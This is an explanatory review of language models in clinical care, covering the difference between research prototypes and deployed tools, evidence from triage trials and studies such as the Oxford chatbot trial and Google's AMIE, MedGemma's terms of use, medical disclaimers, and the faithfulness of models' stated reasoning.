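# Language models in clinical care: research prototypes, deployment and the limits of auditable reasoning

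## What do prototype, clinical deployment and assurance mean?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of a word. Once developers have trained it on very large collections of writing, the same program can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. Clinicians use language models to draft notes and look up evidence, and patients use them to make sense of symptoms and test results. Research groups and companies also release medical models for study, often with a notice that the model must not replace professional medical advice. A model with this notice may differ little in design from one that already informs patient care.

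Use has grown fast. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 study in *JAMA* of OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. The service had 355 monthly active users in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, all of them US physicians, physician assistants or nurse practitioners. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* points out that the company supplied the data and employs three of the study's co-authors, though it did not fund the research. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026, found that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for health reasons and 25% use them to work out what is causing symptoms.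 Regular use is a little lower. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, put use at least once a month at 29% in May, up from 17% two years earlier.

### From a general model to a medical product

Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, divide methods for adapting a general model into those that change its parameters and those that do not. Parameters are the numbers that determine how the model responds to a given input.

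Continued pretraining alters a model's parameters by training it further to predict the next fragment of text, this time on medical text. EHR-R1's developers used 3.5 million patient records for this. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions with good answers, sometimes including the intermediate steps. Experts' time is expensive, so many teams have a stronger model generate the examples. In reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may reflect safety and coherence or, in the simplest schemes, only whether the final answer was right.

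The other layers sit around the model. Developers write instructions that accompany every question and might specify the intended reader or the topics to avoid. They may also add retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question, so that it can use and cite them in its answer. OpenEvidence works this way, with a curated collection and explicit citations, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early evaluations. In *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of 78 studies, Ferreira and Rosa (2026) note that retrieval can fail when the sources are incomplete, outdated or irrelevant.

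Guardrails are checks on what goes into the model and what comes out. For example, a rule might direct anyone who describes crushing chest pain to emergency care, whatever answer the model generated. The interface also matters, including whether a citation is one click away and whether a draft note enters the record before anyone has edited it.

A change in any of these layers can change the advice that reaches a patient, so a good score for the bare model does not show that the product is safe. Google's *MedGemma*, a collection of open models for medical text and images, comes with a warning that a developer who changes only the prompt must validate the result as thoroughly as one who retrains the model. Medical layers also do not reliably make a product better than a general model. In a June 2026 study in *Nature*, OpenEvidence did worse than general-purpose models from Google and OpenAI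 on some clinical tests, according to Realtid's Swedish news report *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*.

Clinicians are part of the system too. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that evidence about the AI function alone, however good, does not cover what happens when a clinician works with it. An accurate function can still contribute to harm if a hurried doctor misreads its output or accepts it without enough checking, a tendency usually called automation bias.

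### Prototype, intended use and deployment

A research prototype is a model or system that its makers release for study or development, without evidence or authorisation for use on patients. MedGemma is an example. Google lists triage and clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care) among the applications developers might build with it. Google also says the model "isn't yet clinical-grade" for image interpretation, and requires developers to validate it for their intended use.

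The label "prototype" refers more to a lack of evidence than to a lack of ability. A prototype may outscore a product that hospitals already use, but a high exam score is weak evidence of how well a model will perform with patients. Ren and colleagues built a test from real hospital data and found a large gap between models' exam results and their accuracy on clinical decisions.

Intended use is what the maker says a product is for. It largely determines whether regulators treat the product as a medical device, so companies have a reason to word it carefully. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026), citing an NBC News report, quotes OpenEvidence's legal notice, which rules out using the product as a diagnostic platform or as a substitute for professional judgement. Yet in the *JAMA* study, 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions and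 13.9% concerned diagnosis. These uses fit the notice if clinicians treat each answer as a reference and then decide for themselves, but this cannot be determined from query logs.

The gap is wider for the public. *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usage policies forbid "tailored advice" without a licensed professional, but a person who asks a chatbot what is causing a symptom usually wants such advice.

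Clinical deployment means the use of a system to diagnose, treat or triage real patients, whether or not anyone has approved that use. It therefore includes the practice Ruprecht describes, in which doctors use chatbots that their health systems have not authorised and sometimes upload patients' information to them.

Research on clinical deployment lags well behind deployment itself. Of the 78 studies that Ferreira and Rosa reviewed, 52 used benchmarks or past records, 17 simulated a clinical workflow, and only nine examined a system in real clinical use.

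### The range of uses

How much evidence a system needs depends on what an error could do and on who might catch it first.

| Use | Example of an error | Who could catch it before it harms the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | The draft note of a visit contains a wrong dose | The clinician who signs the note |
| Record summaries | The summary omits an allergy | A clinician, who may not reread the full record |
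| Advice to clinicians | The system suggests the wrong treatment | The clinician who makes the decision |
| Advice to patients | The system advises less urgent care than the patient needs (under-triage) | Often nobody but the patient |
| Autonomous action | The system renews a prescription that it should have stopped | Possibly nobody |

Physicians report using AI at several of these levels. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% said they used it to summarize research and standards of care, the most common use. For billing codes, charts or visit notes the figure was 28%, for chart summaries also 28% (the groups may overlap), and for help with diagnosis 17%. The question covered all kinds of AI, so some of the diagnostic tools are probably not language models. TechTarget's *73% of patients ask docs for health info* describes health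 assistants for patients that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon announced in early 2026, which accept a user's medical records and offer advice.

Ferreira and Rosa propose three tiers of risk. Administrative drafting and internal summaries are low risk. Clinical documents and decision-support drafts are moderate risk, provided a clinician signs them off. Systems that influence diagnosis or treatment belong in the highest tier, where they would require calibrated statements of confidence, a way for the system to decline to answer, and human review of every output that directly affects a decision.

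The scheme is sensible but does not cover two cases. It has no tier for autonomous action, since even the top tier assumes a human reviewer. Nor does it fit a chatbot that advises someone at home, because no clinician is there to review the advice. The bottom tier is also riskier than it looks, because a summary that a doctor reads before prescribing is part of the treatment decision. Ferreira and Rosa themselves warn that leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a treatment) can do as much harm as inventing a fact, and such an omission is easiest to miss in a summary.

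### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as aviation and rail have long set out the grounds for that confidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use in a stated setting. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, says that developers write the safety case, and that putting the argument on paper lets other people question the evidence and find unstated assumptions.

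An "acceptably safe" system will still make some errors. The rest of the definition limits where the conclusion applies. A safety case for a tool that helps emergency physicians in one hospital would not cover patients using the same tool, and it might no longer hold if the underlying model changed.

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes two common ways to build the argument. Developers can choose properties that the AI function should have, such as robustness to unfamiliar cases, and show that it has them. Or they can start from the harms, work out how the whole system might cause each one, and derive safety requirements from that. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) took the second approach in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They studied the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis,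 and began by defining four clinical hazards in resuscitating septic patients.

The AI Clinician is not a language model, and it had only one task, which kept the list of hazards manageable. Older medical software was narrower still. *Artificial intelligence in health care* gives the examples of infusion pumps and pacemakers, whose functions engineers define tightly to keep their behaviour predictable. A language model accepts any text, so nobody can list in advance everything that users will ask it. This is a large part of why people want to inspect its reasoning.

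### Right, convincing and faithful

Many language models produce a chain of thought, which is step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Developers get it by instructing the model to work in steps or by training it on worked examples. A reasoning record is anything kept to show how a system reached an output, including a chain of thought, cited sources, logged steps and readings of the model's internal activity. Reasoning is auditable to the extent that someone can later check such a record.

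A reader of a chain of thought can easily confuse whether the answer is right, whether the explanation is convincing, and whether the explanation accurately describes the process that produced the answer. Researchers call a convincing explanation plausible and one that accurately describes the process faithful, following the definitions in Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

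Suppose a system reads the file of a breathless patient and recommends a scan for a blood clot in the lung. Its explanation cites a swollen calf and a recent long flight, both of which are in the file, but omits a referral letter in which the referring clinician wrote "probable embolism". The scan finds a clot, so the answer was right, and a physician would probably find the explanation convincing. But if the recommendation depended on that phrase in the letter, the explanation was unfaithful, and the system may miss a clot in the next patient who has a swollen calf and a recent long flight but no such letter.

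A faithful explanation is useful even when the answer is wrong, because a clinician who reads it may spot the bad step. Jacovi and Goldberg worried most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning. Chains of thought can lead readers into the same mistake. *State over Tokens* (2025) observes that they often read like a logical derivation, and warns that this apparent rigour can make users in high-stakes settings overconfident.

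A correct answer does not show that the model's explanation is faithful. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that evaluators must score faithfulness separately, since a model's output can be complete and correct even when the stated reasoning did not cause the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which used 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, correct answers often came with less faithful explanations than incorrect ones did. That result rests on exam questions and on measures of faithfulness that the same paper introduced, so it is suggestive at most. Faithfulness is generally hard to measure because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, points out that researchers have to rely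 on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and can give different results across tasks and models.

Two claims about medical language models depend on the distinctions between prototype, clinical deployment and assurance. One is that research prototypes must not replace professional medical advice. The other is that auditable reasoning can support using a language model in high-stakes care, where a mistake may seriously harm or kill a patient.

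## Why should a research prototype not replace professional medical advice?

The notice for MedGemma sits near the end of a long technical document, Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*. Google does not intend the model's outputs to inform diagnosis, treatment or other clinical decisions directly, and wants people to treat every output as preliminary until they have verified it. It gives few reasons. The argument for a notice like this has four premises:

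1. Nobody has tested the prototype for the use in question.
2. Good exam scores do not predict good results when ordinary people use the model.
3. No clinician examines the patient or follows up.
4. Nobody is accountable for the advice.

If all four premises hold, a patient who relies on the prototype instead of a clinician loses several protections and gets advice of unknown quality. Some of the premises are better supported than others, and developers could make some of them false with enough work.

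### What Google has tested

MedGemma's larger text-only version answered 87.7% of questions correctly on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, compared with 74.9% for the general model that Google built it from. Some of the other tests are small, including an exam set with 25 questions and a test of reading patient records that used 19 invented patients.

Google also says that it has not evaluated or optimised MedGemma for conversations of more than one turn, and that MedGemma may be more sensitive to the wording of a prompt than the general model is. Someone asking about a symptom will probably need several turns and will word the question however it occurs to them, so Google's statements imply that MedGemma is untested as an adviser to patients.

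The premise that the system is untested is also the easiest to remove. If a developer validated a MedGemma product with real patients and got good results, the product would no longer be untested, even if the underlying model had not changed.

### The Oxford trial

The best evidence about exam scores and real users comes from a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026 and described in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026). Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly out of breath. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online, selected to reflect the UK adult population. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. One group used a chatbot, and a control group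 used other sources, such as a search engine or their own judgement.

The study used ten scenarios and three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, the models named the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026). People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in under 44.2%, which was no better than the control group. A GP who worked on the trial says in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that the chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming the condition.

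The 56.3% may matter more than the drop of 60 percentage points in naming conditions, because a person at home mainly needs to know whether to wait, book an appointment or call an ambulance. Identifying the condition did not ensure that the models got the urgency right. Even if every participant had passed on every relevant fact and followed the advice exactly, these models would have recommended the wrong level of care more than four times in ten.

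The researchers examined about 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. Participants often left out information because they did not know what the model needed, and the models gave very different answers to slightly different wordings. Two participants described similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed on the brain. One wrote of the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. In other conversations, the chatbot suggested the correct diagnosis, but the participant did not notice it among the other suggestions or had forgotten it by the end.

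The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario contains, and has a stronger reason to read the answer carefully. But they may also be frightened, confused or in too much pain to type, so it is unclear whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants.

The other obvious objection is that all three models date from 2024 and their makers have since released better ones. The GP writing for Gavi replies, partly correctly, that triage studies with newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

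### Tests of newer chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it independently and reported the results in February in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. In each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

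It did best on semi-urgent cases, where 93.0% of its responses were correct, and badly at both extremes of urgency. It under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours, and recommended too much care in 64.8% of responses about people who could safely have stayed at home.

The headline figure of 51.6% is weak evidence. It comes from four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the case.

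The format of the test also affects the result. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original multiple-choice prompt. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. When they kept the patient wording but required a single-letter answer, the rate was 21%.

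The scorers placed all the free-text "errors" in the 24-to-48-hour category. In these answers, the model had typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go straight to the emergency department if, for example, their blood glucose was high or they could not check it. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe, and did not agree with the original study that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department at once.

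This is good evidence against quoting 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. They also note that each format produced a new answer, so they cannot fully separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring.

ChatGPT Health can show a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about such thoughts, a result that does not depend on the four-point scale. In one case, it appeared in all 16 responses when the patient described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger.

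A physician judged the conditional answers safe, but a physician reads "go now if your ketones are moderate" differently from someone who feels faint and does not know what ketones are. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of triage advice for patients, includes a reply about dizziness that ChatGPT-5.5 gave in May 2026. The medical content was relevant, but the user needed to be asked a specific question, and that question came at the very end, where a dizzy reader could easily miss it. The Oxford participants had similar trouble picking out the useful part of an answer.

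Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, avoided the multiple-choice problem by testing free-text replies. In July 2026 they put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through the ordinary websites. Two respiratory physicians, who did not know which model wrote each reply, scored the replies against standards set in advance. Fifty of the questions described situations that needed immediate emergency care. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of these (8%), Gemini 8 (16%) and Grok 11 (22%). The researchers also asked each question twice, in separate conversations days apart. ChatGPT-5.5's two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions and Grok's for 84.7%.

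*ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and found that newer models were no better overall. The most accurate, o1-mini, reached 78%. Repeating each question and taking the least urgent answer raised accuracy by four percentage points, so in the cases this corrected, the models must have initially recommended more urgent care than necessary.

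The current models probably judge urgency better than GPT-4o did, but the tests used different cases, so their results cannot be compared directly. None of the tests involved patients. They show how a chatbot replies to a clearly written message, and the same kind of evidence misled people about the 2024 models.

### Examination, follow-up and accountability

A chatbot cannot physically examine a patient, and how much this matters depends on the question. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites older studies suggesting that the patient's history alone provides the basis for 75–80% of diagnoses, and doctors already give plenty of advice by telephone. But examination findings do help. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added vital signs, laboratory values and similar data to their vignettes, ChatGPT Health's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%. Most people at home have none of this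 information.

The gain came largely from patients who were not very ill. Among the emergencies, under-triage rose from 46.9% to 56.2% when findings were added, though chance could explain a difference of that size. One asthma case suggests how added findings might fail to help. ChatGPT Health's answer mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A clinician who read this could have challenged the reasoning, while a patient would more likely have found it reassuring.

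Models can partly make up for not examining the patient by asking for information. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 60% made the next step depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Clinicians do the same by telephone, but getting a glucose reading this way depends on the patient having a meter, using it properly and reporting the result.

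The lack of follow-up is harder to fix. Asthma attacks and ketoacidosis are dangerous because they can get worse quickly. Emergency department staff can watch a patient for an hour and repeat measurements, but an ordinary chatbot does nothing until the patient sends another message, and the patient may become too breathless to type one.

A physician remains legally liable for a patient's outcome even if an AI system informed the decision (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026, *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*). When a patient consults a chatbot alone, someone is still responsible, but it is hard to tell who. Xie, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Personal Health Large Language Models and the Negotiation of Medical Authority*, call this diffusion of accountability and trace it to advice that people obtain outside any health system's oversight. They suggest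 measuring, among other things, whether anyone who reviews a complaint can find out which model gave the advice, when, and from what data.

Accountability gives an adviser a reason to be careful and an injured patient someone to complain to, but it does not make the advice correct. It depends more on law and contract than on technology. A company could accept responsibility for its chatbot's advice, which would make this premise false but leave the others unaffected.

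### When there is no doctor to ask

The argument so far compares a chatbot with an available clinician, but many people have no clinician or can't see one soon. Reis and colleagues cite survey evidence that people without regular primary care are particularly likely to ask a chatbot for medical advice. Telling them not to replace their doctor doesn't help much, because their alternatives are a web search, a relative or nothing. A chatbot could be better than these even if it is worse than a doctor.

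The Oxford trial made almost exactly this comparison, since its control group used whatever they normally would. Chatbot users were no better than the control group at deciding where to seek care, and they were worse at identifying the problem. On this evidence, the access argument fails as a defence of the 2024 models, though the trial does not show that chatbots led people to worse decisions about where to seek care than a search engine would have.

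Breda and colleagues at Google have the strongest evidence on the other side. Their system, SymptomAI, ran in the Fitbit app from June 2025 to April 2026, and 13,917 people used it to discuss their own real symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of five versions. In one, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. In the other four, the system interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average. It made no significant difference whether the questions came from a standard medical history or from the model itself.

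The researchers then had clinicians read 517 of the conversations and write their own lists of up to five possible diagnoses. Other clinicians judged all the lists without knowing who had written them. SymptomAI's list contained the right diagnosis significantly more often than the clinicians' lists. Its advantage came from the cases where the clinicians did not feel confident in their own list, and the two performed about equally well in the rest.

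If people in the Oxford study failed with chatbots because they didn't know what to mention, a system that asks questions will do better, and apparently it does. The gap between exam scores and real use would then be partly a design fault that developers can fix. But the Oxford participants also failed to take in correct answers, and SymptomAI's accuracy score doesn't measure that, because Breda and colleagues scored the system's list of diagnoses, while the Oxford researchers scored what the person concluded. A list of five may well include both a harmless condition and a dangerous one, and the user still has to decide whether to go to hospital.

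The comparison with clinicians has limits too. The clinicians could only read a finished transcript and could not question or see the patient. The reference diagnosis was the one the user said a healthcare provider had given them, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported one. Trials in clinics, where clinicians work with a model on their own patients, would be a fairer test of both.

Doctors make mistakes and disagree with each other. In the triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the reviewing physician re-examined 15 contested answers and said what the patient should have done. That opinion fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six cases. The sample was deliberately difficult, but the result shows that professional medical advice is not a fixed standard for judging a chatbot.

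Limited access to doctors does not justify relying on an untested prototype. People who have no doctor have the best reason to ask a chatbot, but they are also the least likely to have anyone who will notice when it is wrong. Their lack of access is a good reason to build something like SymptomAI and test whether users make better decisions with it. Until a system has been tested this way, its users cannot know whether they would have been better off with a search engine.

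### What Google's terms require

The model card describes what Google intends. The legal obligations are in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), a contract that anyone who uses MedGemma accepts. The clauses below matter most for medical use.

| Section | What it provides | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1(a) | "Clinical Use" means any use in diagnosing or treating patients, research studies included | A hospital cannot escape the definition by calling its project research |
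| 3.1 | Developers who copy or share the models must seek authorisation from health regulators where it applies, and must bind their own users to the use restrictions | The obligations travel with the model |
| 3.2 | Nobody may use the models in a way that could lead a regulator to regard Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device | Google stays a supplier of components |
| 3.3 | Developers and their users are solely responsible for the outputs | Google does not answer for what the model writes |
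| 4.3 and 4.4 | Google offers no warranty, accepts no liability for damages and is not giving medical advice | The developer bears the risk |
| 4.5 | The developer must cover Google's costs if someone brings a claim over an injury that the developer's use caused | A patient's lawsuit against Google becomes the developer's expense |
| 4.6 | Google may end the agreement if a regulator seems likely to treat it as a manufacturer, and the developer must then delete every copy | A working product could lose its model |

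The main text of the agreement defines "Clinical Use" but does not ban it. The phrase appears again only in the definition of regulatory authorisation, as one of the things that an authorisation can permit. The agreement also incorporates a separate Prohibited Use Policy, which can add restrictions. Under the main text alone, a developer who obtains the necessary approvals may use MedGemma on patients. This is consistent with the clinical applications that Google suggests for the model.

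The "manufacturer" clause is the clearest example of how a term can protect Google's legal status without making patients safer. A developer could breach it with an excellent, well-tested triage tool if the arrangement made Google look like the maker, yet comply with a poor tool built in a country whose regulator requires no authorisation. Patients benefit from the clause only if it pushes another company to take on a manufacturer's duties.

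The duty to seek authorisation protects patients better, since a regulator may then examine the evidence, but only if the developer complies. Google reserves the right to restrict use remotely, but it is hard to see how it could restrict a copy running on a hospital's own computers.

These terms bind developers, and a patient who is harmed has probably never seen or agreed to them. Google also limits several of the clauses to what the law permits, so courts would decide how far the terms protect Google against a patient's claim.

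### Whether notices protect patients

Medical disclaimers in chatbots' answers have become rarer. These at least reach the patient, whereas a notice in a developer's contract can protect patients only if the developer acts on it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models from five companies, three times each. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

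The study's starting disclaimer rate comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and rates varied widely between companies. Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Still, all four of the 2025 language models included one in about 2% of answers or fewer. The study also reports a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, which is harder to accept. One of the four 2025 image models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave disclaimers for between 26% and 69% of images, depending on the type, and that model alone should bring the average to near 10%.

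Disclaimers were also poorly matched to risk. Across all years, they appeared in 14.1% of answers about managing symptoms, compared with 4.8% of those about emergencies and 2.5% of those about the safety of medicines.

Reis and colleagues gave 227 real patient queries to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that 97% of the 908 answers advised consulting a professional. This appears to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' findings because the two studies used different definitions. Reis and colleagues counted lines such as "I suggest you consult your physician", which Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out because they do not tell the reader anything about the model's limits. It appears that by 2025 most answers no longer included a statement that the model was not a doctor, but still included advice to see one.

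For safety, the second message is probably the more useful, provided it varies with the patient's condition, because advice that nearly everyone receives does little to help the person who really needs to go. It did vary to some extent. All four models gave firmer referrals for more urgent queries, and only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency queries lacked an explicit recommendation to see a professional. But a doctor and a psychologist judged 34% of the queries suitable for self-care or a delayed visit, and at least 90% of the answers to those also contained some form of referral, even if only "see a doctor if it gets worse".

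The models were less reliable at directing seriously ill people to immediate care. GPT-4o gave an urgent referral in only 23 of its 227 answers, and two of those were for low-urgency queries, so at least 19 of the 40 people with high-urgency problems got weaker advice. Some of them may have needed only a prompt appointment, since the high-urgency category covered both "timely" and "urgent" visits. The ratings also came from GPT-4o, whose scores for its own answers agreed only moderately with doctors' scores. The study did not check whether the medical advice was correct.

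Little is known about whether people act on such disclaimers. Reis and colleagues cite one study in which disclaimers seemed to have little effect on what people thought or did, and another in which people who heard one were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. They suspect that the type of disclaimer matters, and that "AI can make mistakes" is weaker than a statement about the patient's particular situation. This is plausible, but *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on these warnings, had participants read standardised conversations and then measured their trust and their confidence in deciding when to rely on the model. Better evidence would have to come from observing what people do about their own symptoms.

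A notice can have legal effect even if nobody heeds it. It records what the maker intended and helps to shift responsibility to the developer or the user, although whether a "talk to your doctor" line changes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies a product is a separate question. A notice makes a patient safer only if it changes a decision, and a generic warning is badly suited to that because it is the same under good and bad answers. If both Oxford participants with the brain haemorrhage had seen "AI can make mistakes" beneath their replies, the warning would have given the same reason for doubt to the one the chatbot sent to hospital and the one it told to lie down.

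## What evidence takes a model from prototype to patient care?

Before a prototype can become a product for patients, its developers need evidence of how it performs in use, and they usually collect the cheapest and safest kinds first. They can test a model with exam questions, conversations that doctors grade, actors who play patients and the records of past patients without putting anyone at risk. They can then run the system silently alongside real care, let people use it under close supervision and, finally, run a randomised trial that measures what happens to patients. Each step can answer a question that earlier steps leave open. Few systems have gone through every step, and some have gone through them out of order.

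### Exam questions and graded conversations

Exam questions have agreed answers, so researchers can use them to compare many models quickly. They test whether a model can recall and apply medical knowledge, but Graham, Auger and colleagues note in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence* that reordering the options or adding "I don't know" as an answer can change a model's performance significantly. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* cites work by Alaa and colleagues in which model rankings could reverse when the test cases came from health records instead, so a hospital that chose the model with the best exam score might be choosing a worse one.

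Graded conversations come closer to testing what a patient or clinician wants from an answer. In HealthBench, a widely used test, physicians write weighted criteria for each conversation, and answers lose points for harmful content. However, a good total can hide a dangerous omission. The same review describes five deliberately difficult cases that Ismail and colleagues wrote, with 184 criteria in total. Leading models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of those marked as essential to safety. More than half of the essential criteria were met by no model. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often models fail, but they show that a model can have a high average and still miss criteria essential to safety.

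In both kinds of test, the researchers include the relevant facts in the question, whereas a clinician usually has to get them from the patient first.

### Simulated patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), actors played patients in 149 scenarios and consulted both AMIE and a primary care physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. The actors and specialist physicians rated the consultations, and AMIE outperformed the primary care physicians on diagnosis. A later simulation, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, covered 100 multi-visit scenarios. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning to be non-inferior to that of 21 physicians, meaning not worse by more than a margin set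 in advance. Google has since tried video consultations with actors, and still describes AMIE as "a research system".

These studies show that a model can ask sensible questions and use the answers. They are less informative about how it compares with doctors, because the doctors had to work by text chat, which few of them normally do. The 2024 paper warns against treating the study as representative of usual practice. Actors are also easier to interview than many patients. They have learned a script with a known diagnosis, whereas the untrained participants in the Oxford trial often left out facts the chatbot needed.

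### AMIE's first real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. Adults with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history and suggested diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinician due to see them received the transcript and a summary.

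A physician watched every conversation live on a shared screen and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if the AI caused serious distress, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards, the same physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished, and the physicians didn't stop any conversation for safety. They spoke up three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. Zero stops in 100 conversations is reassuring, but it is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, so a 3% rate would have meant about 40 stopped conversations if all those patients had used AMIE.

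AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment (90%), and its first choice matched for 55 (56%). A panel took the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's output. However, the clinicians who wrote in those charts had received AMIE's list before the visit, and no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 patients. Some of the diagnoses may therefore agree because the clinician followed AMIE. Accuracy was still high among the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test confirmed, so clinicians following AMIE probably does not explain most of the result.

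AMIE had outperformed clinicians in the simulations, but here physicians who did not know the source rated its diagnoses and management plans as similar in quality to the clinicians', and found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the chat. Real patients tended to rate AMIE lower than actors had in the simulations, and fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential.

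The study leaves large gaps:

- Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so nobody learned whether AMIE would send a dangerously ill patient to hospital.
- The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer.
- Neither patients nor clinicians saw AMIE's management plans.
- There was no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether anyone's health or care improved.

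A randomised study could fill the last gap if it has the right comparison. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces one with the healthcare provider Included Health. Another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), compared two purpose-built agents with a chatbot that had minimal instructions. Everyone in it used some kind of chatbot, so it can show which one prepares patients better, but not whether using any of them is better than using no chatbot.

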